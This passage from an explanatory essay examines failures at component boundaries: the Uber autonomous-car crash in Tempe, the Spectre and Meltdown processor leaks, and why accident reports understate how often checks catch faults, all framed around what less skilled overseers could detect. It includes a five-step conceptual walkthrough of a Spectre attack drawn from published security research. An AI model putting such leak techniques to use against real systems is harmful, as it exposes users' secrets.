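| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
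| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was walking steadily across the road the whole time. A single row listing a "bicycle, standing still" gives an overseer no reason for alarm, and somebody who knew only the current label and position could not have done much better than the software. An overseer can see the error by comparing several rows and asking why a stationary object keeps getting closer to the car's lane.

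The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and doing so might not have been enough, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross only after tracking them under the same label for a while. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its drivers said in interviews that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and the company covered this hazard in their training. The staff who trained drivers therefore knew about the hazard, but the software's design did not reflect that knowledge.

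Uber's engineers had been concerned that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. So when the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second to check the hazard and give the human operator a chance to take over. It did not alert her that this pause had begun. After the pause, even the strongest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

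Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking system for two reasons, both involving a boundary between components. The two companies thought that Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Later tests suggested that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The last safeguard was the operator, whose job was to watch the road. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. A driver looking through the windscreen can recognise someone crossing the road without understanding lidar or path prediction. Here a less skilled overseer could judge the whole situation more easily than the output of each module.

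However, people do not keep up that kind of attention for long. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had cut from two operators per car to one about five months earlier, and supervisors said they seldom reviewed the video from the camera facing the operator.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false emergency braking in tests at up to 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That software included many other changes, so the simulation does not show how much keeping earlier positions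 would have helped by itself.

### A leak that the contract did not cover

In all these cases, an engineer with access to both sides of the boundary could have written a fairly simple test for the fault. Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in computer processors that became public in January 2018, were much harder to anticipate. The interface here is the instruction set, the published list of what each instruction to the processor does. Programmers rely on it without knowing how a particular processor works inside.

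Fast processors save time by predicting which path a program will take. When the information needed to choose between two paths is still on its way from memory, the processor starts work on the more likely one. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and returns to the point of the choice. The program then gets the same results as if the processor had waited, as the instruction set requires. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that this process can still reveal secrets.

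Suppose a program has a list of ten items and looks up an item only after checking that its number is within the list. An attack can then work like this:

1. The attacker makes many valid requests, which leads the processor to guess that the check will pass.
2. The attacker requests an item far beyond the end of the list, where the program keeps a secret.
3. While it waits for the length of the list, the processor guesses that the check will pass and reads the secret, which happens to be 80. It then uses this number to fetch entry 80 from a second table.
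4. The length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards its work. But entry 80 remains in the cache, a small memory that holds recently used data for quick access.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each entry in the second table. Entry 80 arrives faster than the others, so the secret must be 80.

The programmer had included the right check and the processor had returned the right results, so both had done what the interface required. According to Kocher and colleagues, people had assumed that the processor's wrong guesses had no security implications because it undid them. *SoK* (2021), a paper on software defences against Spectre, explains that the processor erases the effects a programmer can see, but changes to the cache can remain.

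Meltdown also uses traces in the cache but does not depend on wrong guesses about a program's path. On affected Intel processors, a program that tried to read the kernel's memory got an error. Before the error took effect, the processor could read the forbidden data and run the next few instructions, which left a trace of that data in the cache. A patch that protected against Meltdown did not protect against Spectre.

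Checking a processor against its instruction set would not have exposed either leak if the check compared only results. Chip engineers compare a design with a reference model, but this comparison cannot reveal the leaks if the model leaves out timing. A formal proof that the processor always returns the right results would have the same limitation. The concept scores described earlier pose a similar problem because their decimals carried information that their names did not suggest, although that information at least passed through the official interface.

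Spectre also weakened the isolation between programs, a safeguard that is supposed to work even when nobody notices an error. Operating systems and web browsers keep programs apart so that a fault in one cannot expose another's data. Kocher and colleagues wrote a program in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the browser running it. They confirmed that Spectre worked on processors from several manufacturers and estimated that billions of devices contained vulnerable designs.

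Finding the leak took knowledge of both sides of the boundary and a suspicion that timing mattered. Researchers had been extracting secrets from cache timing for years, and processor designers knew that wrong guesses changed the cache, but someone had to connect these facts. A less skilled overseer with a complete list of the processor's promised behaviour would have had no reason to look for a leak, because the list did not include what the processor must keep secret.

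Kocher and colleagues recommended that instruction sets include a description of what a processor may leak, so that hardware and software designers would agree on it. This would turn some boundary errors into local ones. But it would cover only the kinds of leak that someone had thought to list, and researchers have since demonstrated many variants of the two attacks (*Penetrating Shields*, 2023).

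### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports describe the faults that got through but rarely count the ones that module checks caught, so they cannot provide a detection rate. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board remarked that reviewers in a programme of that size handle "literally thousands of problems". NASA's investigators likewise wrote that spacecraft projects usually have enough checks to catch mistakes before they become critical. The official account of the Ariane explosion could be identical whether reviewers had caught 4,999 faults and missed one, a detection rate of 99.98%, or caught nine and missed one, a rate of 90%.

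Accidents also give a distorted picture of where faults occur. Faults that a module's own tests catch seldom cause accidents, so the faults that do are more likely to involve boundaries. Interface faults make up between 39% and 68% of the faults recorded in ordinary projects, but 100% of any set of accidents chosen because they involved a boundary. None of the systems involved was also built without separate modules, so we can't tell whether, for example, Ariane 5's engineers would have noticed the oversized number in an undivided design.

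The cause that investigators name depends partly on their rules. NASA defined a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain of events that someone could have controlled. Its investigators therefore named the use of the wrong unit of measurement as the root cause and listed inadequate testing and communication among eight contributing causes. Under a different rule, they might have chosen the missing end-to-end test. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare investigated themselves. Their technical explanations are detailed and plausible, but a company may be more willing to describe a faulty file than a poor management decision.

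The evidence that a particular check would have worked is strongest for Ariane 5, because investigators ran the guidance software with data from the actual flight and reproduced the failure. For CrowdStrike, simple arithmetic shows that a count would have revealed the mismatch. For the orbiter, NASA's investigators wrote only that an earlier comparison "might have uncovered" the wrong unit.

Even a check that would certainly have worked looks more obvious after the accident than before it. In NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director called the confusion over units a "simple error", but it was simple to understand only once someone had found it. Until then, the navigators just knew that some part of their thruster model was wrong, and a wrong unit was one of many possible explanations.

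The number of possible checks can be large. If a system has 200 interfaces, and each has ten properties that could be wrong, such as the unit, the number of fields and the highest permitted value, there are 2,000 comparisons to make. At five minutes each, they would take a person about 167 hours, and a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms. A program could do most of these comparisons in seconds, but only for properties that someone had already written down. Nobody had written down the highest speed that Ariane's guidance software could handle, or which secrets someone might infer from a processor's timing.

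Almost everyone who checked the modules in these cases was an expert. The cases show that experts can fail to look across a boundary, but they do not directly compare experts with less skilled overseers. The operator in Tempe comes closest to a less skilled overseer, but she was not watching the road, so her case is weak evidence of what an attentive person could have learned from the car's separate modules.
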